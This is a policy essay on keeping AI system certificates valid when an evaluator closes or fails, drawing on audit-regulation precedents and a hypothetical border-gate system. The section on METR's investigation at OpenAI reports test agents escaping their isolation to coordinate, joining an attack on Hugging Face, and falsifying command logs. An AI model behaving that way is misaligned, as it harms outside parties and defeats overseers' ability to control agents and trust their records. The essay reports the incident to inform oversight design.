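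Frequent updates are the strongest reason to treat AI differently from medical devices. Nine months covers three versions of the border system, but would cover about 39 versions of a system updated weekly. A period measured only in months therefore allows very different amounts of untested change. The regulator could instead let the grace period continue only while the developer leaves the system unchanged or has each update independently tested, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Even an unchanged system needs a final deadline, because attackers keep finding new methods.

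If the border gates were among the 60 systems, and nothing suggested that their evaluator had done bad work, a twelve-month grace period would be reasonable. It would run to month 22, three months longer than European law allows after a closure. The developer would have to apply to a successor within the first few weeks and freeze the software. If the developer released the month-12 update without an independent test, the grace period would end that day.

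## Moving the file to a new evaluator and choosing what to test again

Suppose a second evaluator agrees to take over the border gates' certificate at month 10. How much it has to test again depends largely on the first evaluator's records. It can check much of the original work by reviewing the file if the file is complete, but if it has only the certificate, it has to start the evaluation over in what remains of the grace period.

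### What the file should contain

| What the successor needs | For the border gates | The problem if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact version tested | The month-0 software and its hash | Nobody can tell which software the results describe |
| Prompts and settings | The matching score, camera settings and image compression | A rerun may give different error rates for no visible reason |
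| Test items | The pairs of photographs, and any masks used as attacks | The successor has to build a new test and can't compare its results with the old ones |
| Scoring code | The program that counts wrong decisions | An error in the counting stays hidden |
| Raw outputs | The similarity score for every pair | Only averages are left |
| Failed runs | Tests that crashed or that the evaluator repeated | The evaluator may have reported only its best run |
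| Access terms | The contract on what the developer showed the evaluator and could cut from the report | The successor may mistake a narrow test for a broad one |
| Reasons behind judgments | Notes on why the evaluator left out blurred photographs or approved the month-6 update | The successor has to make each decision again or take it on trust |

The successor can start with the checks that take the least work. It compares the hash in the file with the hash of the software it received, then runs the scoring code on the raw outputs to see whether it reproduces the published error rates. If it does, the successor can run the month-0 software on a few hundred of the old test items and compare the scores one by one. A mismatch at any point means the file is incomplete or somebody made a mistake, and the successor should find out which before relying on anything else in the file.

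Raw outputs matter because an average can hide what the successor needs to know. Reynolds argues that reports should keep enough detail for the claims that people will later base on them, because different situations can produce the same average. Suppose the gates wrongly accepted 10 of 10,000 pairs of photographs, which just meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. If 8 of the 10 came from the 500 pairs of close relatives, the gates accept 1.6% of impostors who use a close relative's passport. A successor can find this in minutes from the individual results, but would have to repeat the test if it had only the average.

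The file should include failed runs because they can change what a pass means, although evaluators have the least reason to keep them. If a system has a 30% chance of passing a test and the evaluator runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A file that contains only the successful run makes a poor system look good. Some repeats are legitimate, for instance after a camera fails, so the file should also record why the evaluator ran the test again.

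Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be traceable and, where possible, automated and reproducible. That would make most of the file much easier to hand over, but not the evaluator's judgments. If the evaluator approved the month-6 update after a phone call with the developer's engineers, and nobody took notes, the successor can't reconstruct the reasons from the data.

### Why AI files are hard to hand over

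A test set loses its value if the developer sees it, because the developer can then train the system on the answers. The old evaluator should therefore send the photographs directly to the new one. If the old evaluator has already closed, the only copy left may be with the developer, or with a liquidator who doesn't know what it is. The photographs may also be personal data that people agreed to share only with the old evaluator.

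A successor that suspects a leak can collect new photographs and compare results on the old and new sets. If the current gates do much worse on the new pairs, the developer may have trained on the old ones, or the new pairs may be harder. If any leak happened after month 0, running the month-0 version on both sets can help distinguish these explanations. If that version does equally well on both, the new pairs are no harder, and a leak becomes the more likely explanation.

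Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. The old evaluator usually promised not to share what it learned about the system, so the successor needs the developer's permission to read the file. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize material that the developer won't share directly. Both are reasonable ways to conduct an audit, but they leave little to pass on if the auditor disappears. To avoid this, the developer could place a copy of the material in escrow with a third party, which would release it if the evaluator is lost.

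The successor may also be unable to get the version that the evaluator tested. The border agency can keep an old copy of the gates' software, but an old version of a hosted model is available only from the developer, which may have retired it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR encountered most of these problems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)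 describes the researchers' findings and the terms on which they worked.

This investigation covered only one incident and did not involve transferring a certificate. But like a successor evaluator, the researchers had to use someone else's records to work out how a system behaved.

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits, and METR took no payment. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover, provided the records, and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on, read most of the records. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) concluded that the same company had supplied the tool, funded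 the investigation and been its subject.

OpenAI had shut down the model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written but couldn't ask it new questions or rerun it under different conditions. A new evaluator is in the same position if the developer has retired the tested version.

The choice of records also affected the findings. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which they already had. They revised and expanded their report substantially after each return visit. A successor should therefore ask how the developer chose the records it handed over, and should get the whole set if it can.

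In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record, making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. An evaluator that tests AI agents should keep its logs where the agents can't reach them, or its successor may inherit logs the agents have edited.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes too. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had lied, and they doubted that they would have noticed. They didn't have time to read everything themselves. They could have reduced the risk by having a rival company's model check a sample, but OpenAI might not have let them share its transcripts outside the company.

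None of this makes the findings wrong, and many of them are embarrassing for OpenAI. But the work depended on one company's goodwill. A developer that doesn't want to know what a successor evaluator might find can offer fewer credits or none. The border gates would be much cheaper to check, because a face-matching test produces numbers instead of millions of words.

### Three levels of re-certification

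A new evaluator can review the file, retest part of the system or reassess all of it. The right choice depends on why the previous evaluator disappeared, what has changed since the test and how much of the file survives.

| Level | What the successor does | When it is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the file | Recalculates the results and confirms that the tested version is still in use | The evaluator closed or lost its accreditation for a reason unrelated to its testing, the file is complete, and nothing relevant has changed |
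| Partial retest | Also repeats the tests behind any claim that is now in doubt | The system has changed, or the evaluator's fault affected only certain tests |
| Full reassessment | Tests every claim again with its own methods | The evaluator fabricated results, nobody can tell how far the fault reaches, or the file is missing |

If the border gates' evaluator simply closed, reviewing the file wouldn't be enough, because the developer has retrained the model three times. Each retraining invalidates both error rates, so the successor would have to measure them again, but it could keep the result for the doors' speed. If the evaluator had also left the hardest photographs out of its checks on the updates, the successor would need to include them in its own impostor test. If the evaluator had invented the original measurements, every claim would need a new test.

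It is harder to decide how much to retest when an evaluator loses its accreditation for an unknown reason. Repeating every test on a rumor would be wasteful, but reviewing only the file assumes that the file is honest. The successor could begin by retesting the results that a dishonest evaluator would have had most reason to fake, such as narrow passes, along with a few chosen at random. If the new results differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain, the successor should do a full reassessment.

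Under European law, the successor must complete a full assessment after a closure or withdrawal for the certificate to remain valid. The lighter levels are still useful because a notified body has to decide whether to accept responsibility for a system months before it finishes that assessment.

Financial audit offers some evidence that a new evaluator finds errors the old one missed. *Data Points* (2025), from the American audit regulator PCAOB, reports that about 3% of companies a year had to make a serious correction to their published accounts between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of those corrections came within a year after the company changed auditors, although only 11% of companies change auditors in an average year. By Bayes' rule, a company that had just changed auditors had roughly an 8% chance of such a correction (0.03 × 0.30 ÷ 0.11), against about 2.4% for the others. Some of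 this difference may come from new auditors finding old errors, but companies with bad accounts are also more likely to lose their auditors, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

### BF Borgers and the copied audits

In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees publicly traded companies, had to decide how much to re-check at hundreds of companies. It had found that their audit firm, BF Borgers, had systematically failed to do its work. According to the SEC (2024), staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that neither the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, nor a second reviewer had carried out.

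The faulty work went into at least 1,625 filings between January 2021 and June 2023, according to the SEC's order, quoted in Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024). That was at least 75% of the filings in which the firm's 369 clients had used its work. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $14 million in penalties, and accepted an immediate, permanent ban on auditing for SEC filings.

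A successor that only checked whether the file was complete might have approved it, because it recorded the right meetings and signatures. The timing of the approvals revealed the fraud. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) explains that one employee had entered three people's electronic approvals within seconds of each other. The clients would not normally have seen these records. Anyone who takes over an AI evaluator's file should therefore check when people created and signed its documents, and compare the file with the same evaluator's files for other years and clients.

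The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) set out what the clients had to do:

- In any annual report filed from May 3, 2024, a new auditor had to have audited every year shown, including years that BF Borgers had already signed off.
- In any quarterly report filed from that date, a new auditor had to have reviewed every quarter shown. A review is a lighter check than an audit.
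- A company waiting for approval to sell new shares had to replace any BF Borgers figures in its application with newly audited or reviewed ones.
- Companies didn't necessarily have to amend reports they had already filed, but had to consider whether those reports contained errors that needed correcting.

So the amount of new work depended on which figures companies still needed to publish, and much of the old work never had to be repeated. That is a sensible way to limit the cost. For the border gates, it would mean testing the version now in use, and testing the retired versions from months 3 and 6 only if somebody needs to know whether they let impostors through.

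The rule also made no exception for adequate audits, which may have supported up to a quarter of the filings, so those clients had to pay for new work too. But the firm's own papers were the only quick way to tell the good audits from the bad, and the firm had faked them. The accounting professor Kecia Williams Smith told Bloomberg Tax, "Those audit opinions cannot be relied on, period" (*Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void*, 2024).

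Clients then had to compete for new auditors. In a May 20 order, the SEC (2024) gave clients that had already reported a delay 30 extra days to file their quarterly reports, instead of the usual five, partly because the number of qualified replacements was limited. BF Borgers lost 149 clients in the second quarter of 2024, and 47 firms took on at least one of them, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024). Many other clients were still looking. An AI developer would probably have far fewer qualified successors to choose from, a handful at most.

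### Why Arthur Andersen's clients had it easier

The SEC was much more lenient in 2002, when prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms. Under the SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002), audit reports that Andersen had signed by March 14 stayed usable. If a company later needed an old report reissued and couldn't get Andersen to do it, the company could file a clearly marked copy. Andersen could also finish audits in progress if it assured its clients that its quality controls were still working.

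Clients that preferred to leave could publish unaudited accounts on time, with a warning on the cover, and generally had 60 days to replace them with accounts audited by another firm. Companies selling shares to the public for the first time were not eligible, according to the SEC (2002). That exception makes sense, because investors in a new company have no earlier audited accounts to rely on.

| | Arthur Andersen, 2002 | BF Borgers, 2024 |
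| --- | --- | --- |
| The accusation | Obstruction of justice | Systematically faked audits |
| Could the firm continue? | Yes, for some months and with assurances about quality | No |
| Old audit reports in new filings | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Extra time for clients | Generally 60 days to supply audited accounts | 30 days for delayed quarterly reports |

The difference is mostly justified, because obstructing an investigation doesn't show that a firm faked its other clients' audits. Andersen's old reports needed at most a review of the file, while BF Borgers' clients needed new audits of everything they still had to publish.

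But the SEC relied heavily on Andersen's own assurances. When a jury convicted the firm in June 2002, the SEC (2002) was still investigating Andersen's role in the collapse of the energy company Enron, and it left the relief in place until Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. A regulator that treats an AI evaluator this way should at least check some of the old certificates itself.

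### How many certificates to check

Suppose an evaluator has issued 200 certificates and 20 of them are unsound, but nobody knows which. A regulator picks 20 of the 200 at random and checks them thoroughly. The chance that it misses every unsound one is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181 ≈ 0.11.

The fractions fall slightly because each sound certificate that the regulator draws leaves one fewer among those that remain.

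| Certificates checked | Chance of missing all 20 unsound ones |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 27 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 0.9% |

The regulator therefore needs to check 27 certificates to bring the chance of finding no unsound ones below 5%. This assumes that a check always detects an unsound certificate. If checks detect only four in five, the chance of finding none with 27 checks rises to about 9%.

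If all 27 sampled certificates turn out to be sound, the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 of the 200 are unsound, but there could still be several. If five were unsound, a sample of 27 would miss them all about 48% of the time, and the regulator would have to check 90 to bring that below 5%. It should therefore check the certificate of every system that could do serious damage and sample only the rest.

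The regulator can check fewer certificates if it knows which ones are likely to be unsound. If it learns that all 20 unsound certificates came from one team, which issued 60 of the 200, it needs to check only seven of that team's certificates to have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. It should still check a few from other teams in case the tip is wrong. Once it finds an unsound certificate, it should check all the rest of that team's certificates, because the remaining clients need to know whether theirs are sound.

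### How many trials for one system

A successor that retests a single system has to decide how many trials to run. If the system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 300 staff attempts at the gates are based on this calculation. If the gates reject all 300, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a rate of 1% or more would reject every attempt less than 5% of the time.

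As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*. Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible when a program compares stored photographs, but not when people have to walk through a gate.

If one trial fails, the successor needs 473 trials in total to show with the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It should decide before it starts how many failures it will allow. If it keeps adding trials until the results look good, a bad system will eventually have a lucky stretch, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

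The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 30 members of the border agency's staff each try to get through the gates ten times with the same borrowed passport. If the gates reject a person once, they will probably do so the other nine times. In the extreme case, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and if nobody gets through, they show only that the rate is below about 10%. The successor would learn more from 300 people who each try once, with passports of varying age and quality. It would also need separate trials for masks, since 300 failed attempts with borrowed passports show almost nothing about how the gates handle a disguise.

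## Writing certification rules that prepare for an evaluator's loss

A successor that takes over the border gates' certificate at month 10 can work only with what somebody arranged at month 0. Once the evaluator has gone, it is too late to start keeping the file, setting money aside or looking for a firm willing to step in. Regulators can require these arrangements in their rules now. California's agency has until January 2028 to write its procedures for IVOs, and the regulatory news service MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027.

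### Notice before an evaluator closes

European law already requires an evaluator to tell its clients at least a year before a planned closure. A certification scheme can put the same duty in its contracts with evaluators and require them to tell buyers too. But giving notice can hasten the closure, because clients stop signing contracts and staff look for other jobs, so an evaluator that still hopes to survive has a strong reason to keep quiet. An evaluator that suddenly runs out of money can't give a year's notice at all.

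Certification rules could provide earlier warning by requiring an evaluator to tell its accreditation body, in confidence, when it has less than six months' money left or depends too heavily on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They add that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI because it has so few developers. Dependence also threatens the evaluator's survival, since a firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer may close when that developer leaves.

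The scheme can require evaluators to send a short monthly confirmation that their work is continuing, so that clients find out sooner if one shuts down without telling them. If an evaluator retests every quarter and closes at a random moment, clients see the first missed retest about six weeks later on average. Monthly confirmations cut that delay to about two weeks.

A certification rule for the loss of an evaluator has to cover more than bankruptcy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A rule limited to bankruptcy would likewise miss an evaluator that had stopped responding.

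### A successor named in advance

Each certificate can name a second evaluator that has agreed in writing to take over. The developer pays this successor a retainer, and once a year the successor checks that it can still open the test file and has staff who understand the file.

This arrangement fails if too many developers name the same successor. In the earlier example, an evaluator left 60 orphaned certificates, and each of five successors could reassess three systems per quarter. If 40 of the 60 developers had named the same successor, the last would wait more than three years. The scheme should therefore limit how many of one evaluator's certificates a successor can promise to take. With a twelve-month grace period, the limit would be 12 per successor, just enough to cover all 60. The successor also shouldn't depend on the same testing tool as the first evaluator, because a fault in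 that tool could disqualify both.

Easy transfer, however, lets a developer shop for a lenient successor. If each evaluator mistakenly passes 10% of unsafe systems, and their mistakes are independent, a developer who quietly submits an unsafe system to five evaluators has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one pass.

Naming the successor at month 0 removes most of this freedom, because the developer has to choose before it knows what it might want to hide. The developer should need the regulator's permission to change its choice after the evaluator is lost, and the scheme should record every application, including those refused. These rules also help honest firms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

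### A clearinghouse that assigns the work

Developers couldn't shop for evaluators if someone else made the assignments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Companies would opt in and pay fees to fund the auditors.

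Such a body would be well placed to deal with the loss of an evaluator because it would know which auditors had capacity, could put the riskiest systems first, and would already have funding. But the memo's four recommendations, which cover oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of audits, include no rule for the certificates of an auditor that closes or loses its accreditation. A developer that hadn't opted in would also have to find a new auditor itself.

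The clearinghouse would be a single point of failure. Accreditation, funding and assignments could all stop at once if it lost its budget, even if every auditor was doing good work. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that Congress therefore has to make sure agencies can still play a meaningful role in overseeing private auditors. The same decisions are a reason to worry about a federal clearinghouse. CAISSI recently lost two directors within a few months, which shows how quickly a small federal unit can be disrupted.

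The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends separating the structure and funding of safety specifications, infrastructure and evaluation from the start. If the clearinghouse failed, auditors could then keep testing to the existing specifications while somebody repaired it. It would also help to have the successor named in the certificate take over if the clearinghouse doesn't assign a new evaluator within 30 days.

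### Keeping the test file with a neutral holder

The scheme can require the evaluator to place its test file in escrow with a neutral third party before the certificate takes effect, and to add to the file after every retest.

Published results are a poor substitute. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for reporting AI test results and applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

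The reproducible audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would do much to fix this, but they exempt techniques unique to the auditor. That exemption is reasonable while the auditor is in business and has trade secrets to protect, but those techniques are lost when it closes. The escrow file should include them, sealed until the auditor closes.

Storing the test records costs little. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs went through 5,835 technical tests for its certificate, according to the company's *What is AIUC-1*. Even at 100 kilobytes per test, the records would take up less than 600 megabytes. Most of the cost is in preparing the file and checking that someone unfamiliar with it can use it. An escrow holder that never opens the file may find out at month 10 that the evaluator deposited an empty folder or lost the password.

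The strongest objection is that each additional copy of the test materials increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues warn that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that shouldn't circulate widely. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, the chance of a leak over a four-year certificate is about 4% with one copy and about 8% with two, assuming the copies leak independently. An agency might accept that risk for photographs of faces, but not for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous.

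Encryption reduces the risk. The developer, the escrow holder and the regulator can each hold one share of the key, with any two shares needed to open the file. A thief who broke into the escrow holder's computers couldn't read it, and the developer alone couldn't block its release. For the most dangerous material, the deposit should contain only a hash and a description of the method, while the material itself stays in a secure room at the developer. The successor may then have to write some new questions, but the added security justifies the extra work.

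Evaluators can also plant distinctive "canary" items in a test set. If a model later reproduces one, its developer has probably trained it on the test, and the successor evaluator knows that it needs new test material.

### Money for an orderly closure

An evaluator that has run out of money can't pay people to answer questions or organize files. Suppose the evaluator with 60 certificates needs four employees, each paid $15,000 a month, for three months to hand everything over. The handover would cost $180,000, or $3,000 per certificate, which the evaluator could collect when it issues each one.

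Reassessing the systems costs far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of a frontier system could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels and $1 million or more at the next. Even at $300,000 each, 60 new audits would cost $18 million. If an evaluator has a 5% chance of closing in any year, insurance to pay for a new audit would cost at least $15,000 per certificate per year, before the insurer's costs and profit. A scheme could reasonably require a fund for the handover and let developers decide whether to insure against the cost of reassessment.

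The money for an evaluator's closure has to be held outside its accounts, or its creditors may claim it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent nonprofit administer a pooled fund to pay assessors. A similar nonprofit could hold the closure money.

Insurance is least reliable when an evaluator has committed fraud, because the insurer will probably refuse to pay. A pooled fund could cover that case, but it could run out if a downturn closed several evaluators in one year. Evaluators might also take more risks if others paid for their failures, so the fund should charge firms with weak finances more.

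### A register with the current status of every certificate

The border agency had only a dead telephone line and a notice on a website. A public register could have given it the version tested, the date of the last passed test, the name of the successor and the certificate's current status.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "live AI assurance tracker", a public platform listing each company's policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and its recent audit conclusions. They don't include the auditor's own status, so the tracker could still show a favorable conclusion after the audit firm had closed.

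Evaluation Cards include a status field that records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, out of date or replaced by a newer version. This is close to what is needed, but it doesn't cover the organization that ran the test. Another field records whether the developer or an outsider produced a result, so a result from an evaluator that has since closed would still appear as an outside one. The status field is also voluntary, and the website leaves it out when it is blank, whereas a blank in a safety register should count as a warning.

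The register will be wrong if it depends on somebody reporting bad news, as happened with the closed laboratory on CPSC's active list. The monthly confirmation solves this problem because the register can automatically mark a certificate "unconfirmed" when no confirmation arrives.

The status "under investigation" may also drive away an innocent evaluator's clients, so the register should give the reason for a change and show any appeal. A useful model is the *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* from DNV, a certification company. DNV's suspension notices state the reason, the start date and the right to appeal, normally within 21 days. DNV sends these notices to the certified company, whereas a register would also inform buyers.

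Running a register doesn't have to cost much. The engineers' association IEEE charges new lead assessors $999 a year to take part in its licensing and product registry program for AI. But a register funded by fees must keep an evaluator's entries after the evaluator stops paying, because that is when buyers need them most.

### Certificates that end with untested updates

A certificate should end on its expiry date or when the system has changed too much since its last test, whichever comes first. Under the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues propose, an important change, such as to the model version or safety settings, would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody has reviewed it. They acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on how large a change must be to count, a question R-BED's table is meant to answer.

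The review requires a working evaluator. Without one, a certificate "pending review" could stay that way indefinitely, so the rule needs a deadline for finding a successor. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose has no rule for the audits a firm signed before losing its accreditation.

Tying expiry to updates also gives developers a reason to delay useful updates or combine several into one. Exempting urgent security fixes addresses the most harmful delays, and limiting the total change since the last test removes the reason to combine updates.

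AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, already combines quarterly retests with a 12-month expiry date, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the developer find and fix gaps in its controls and then tests the agent, after which an outside firm audits the evidence. Desai, who runs Schellman, has written that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews, and the same concern applies to AIUC's role.

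If the outside firm closes, the developer can probably replace it. Schellman was the first authorized auditor, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4. The replacement would first need access to the agent's code, settings and logs, which Sensiba lists among what an auditor must review.

Losing AIUC would be much worse. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reasonably argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. But a series of bad certificates could then bankrupt the company that has to withdraw them, and customers would lose their insurance at the same time.

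Neither Schellman nor Zeltser describes a rule for what happens to certificates if AIUC or an auditor disappears. AIUC could fix much of this by agreeing now on who would take over its tests and records. One candidate is the accountants' institute AICPA, which Bramwell (2026) reports is AIUC's partner in a joint offering, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Meanwhile, buyers should follow Zeltser's advice to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

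### Checks by a second evaluator

A second evaluator can repeat some of the first one's tests while the first is still in business. This can expose bad work early, and if the first evaluator closes, another firm already knows some of the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits as one way for an oversight body to inspect auditors. Repeated testing is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party.

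The scheme has to define in advance what counts as a disagreement between evaluators. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings may account for much of this, so the second evaluator should use the first one's settings before accusing anyone of bad work.

A full second audit would double the cost, which a large company could afford but a small developer might not. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. Random checks cost much less. If a second evaluator repeats 20 of an evaluator's 200 audits and all 200 clients share the bill, each pays about 10% more. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 200 certificates were unsound, a sample of 20 had an 89% chance of including at least one unsound certificate. Clients should pay in proportion to their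 audit fees, so that small developers don't subsidize large ones.

US audit regulation offers a timetable for inspecting evaluators. The PCAOB has to inspect firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, and it publishes a report on each inspection. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reason to suspect that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. An AI scheme could face the same pressure if one evaluator were responsible for most of the certificates, because a bad finding would leave them all without an evaluator at once. Having successors ready would make it easier to publish such a finding.

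### Model clauses

A regulator could adopt the following clauses, and a buyer could put most of them in its contract. The time periods in them are starting points for a system that changes every few months.

For every certificate:

1. The certificate identifies the version tested, the successor evaluator and the holder of the test file. The evaluator deposits the file before the certificate takes effect.
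2. Every month, the evaluator confirms in the public register that it is still doing the work. After one missed confirmation, the register marks its certificates "unconfirmed". After two in a row, clause 4 applies, starting from the date of the first.
3. While a certificate is unconfirmed or has lost its evaluator, the developer may release only updates that an independent evaluator has tested and urgent fixes for a known security flaw. It sends the regulator its own test results for each fix within seven days.

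If the evaluator closes:

4. The certificate stays valid for up to 12 months. It ends early if the successor has not accepted the file and the developer's application within 60 days, or if the developer breaks clause 3.

If the evaluator loses its accreditation:

5. The accreditation body publishes the reason. If the reason has nothing to do with testing or independence, clause 4 applies. Otherwise, or if the body gives no reason, the operator limits the system to the uses with the best evidence, and the successor repeats the most important safety tests within 90 days. If the system passes, clause 4 applies from the date of the loss. If it fails, or nobody has tested it by then, the certificate ends.

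If a regulator, court or reviewer finds the evaluator's work deficient:

6. The regulator publishes the tests, dates and systems that the fault may have affected. The certificate immediately stops covering any claim that depends on those tests. The operator may keep using the system only if another safeguard covers the same risk.
7. The regulator chooses who repeats the tests. The closure fund pays, unless the developer knew about the fault or contributed to it.
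8. If more than one of clauses 4 to 6 applies, the operator and developer follow the strictest.

The table applies the clauses to the hypothetical border gates at month 10.

| What happened | What the clauses require |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluator closed without telling anyone | The register shows "unconfirmed" at month 10 and a closure at month 11. The successor has until month 12 to accept the file. The month-12 update waits for an independent test, and the certificate lasts until month 22 at most |
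| The evaluator lost its accreditation, and nobody gave a reason | The outdoor gates close. The successor repeats the tests for both error rates by month 13. If the gates pass, the certificate can last until month 22 |
| A technician left the hardest photographs out of the impostor checks from month 2 | The certificate stops covering the rate of accepted impostors for the updates at months 3, 6 and 9. The agency returns to the month-0 version or has officers compare every face until a new evaluator has repeated the test |

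Clause 2 takes effect only after two missed confirmations in a row because a functioning evaluator may occasionally forget one. If it misses 2% of its monthly confirmations at random, it has about a 62% chance of missing at least one during a four-year certificate (1 − 0.98⁴⁸), but only about a 2% chance of missing two in a row. A false alarm would delay the developer's untested updates until the next confirmation arrived.

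The clauses can't override the law. If European law requires the gates' certificate, then after a closure the certificate lasts only until month 19, and Article 36 seems to require the successor's written confirmation when the evaluator closes. The successor could sign a conditional letter at month 0, but an authority might not accept a promise made ten months earlier about software that has since changed three times.

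A developer could also abuse the exception for urgent fixes by adding an ordinary retraining to a small security patch. The seven-day report makes this riskier for the developer, but only if the regulator employs someone who can interpret the test results.

Clause 8 matters when evidence against the evaluator emerges late. Suppose the evaluator closes at month 10, the successor accepts the file, and at month 14 a former employee proves that the evaluator invented the impostor results. The closure clause alone would let the gates run for another eight months. Under clause 6, the agency would have to put officers beside the gates that day.
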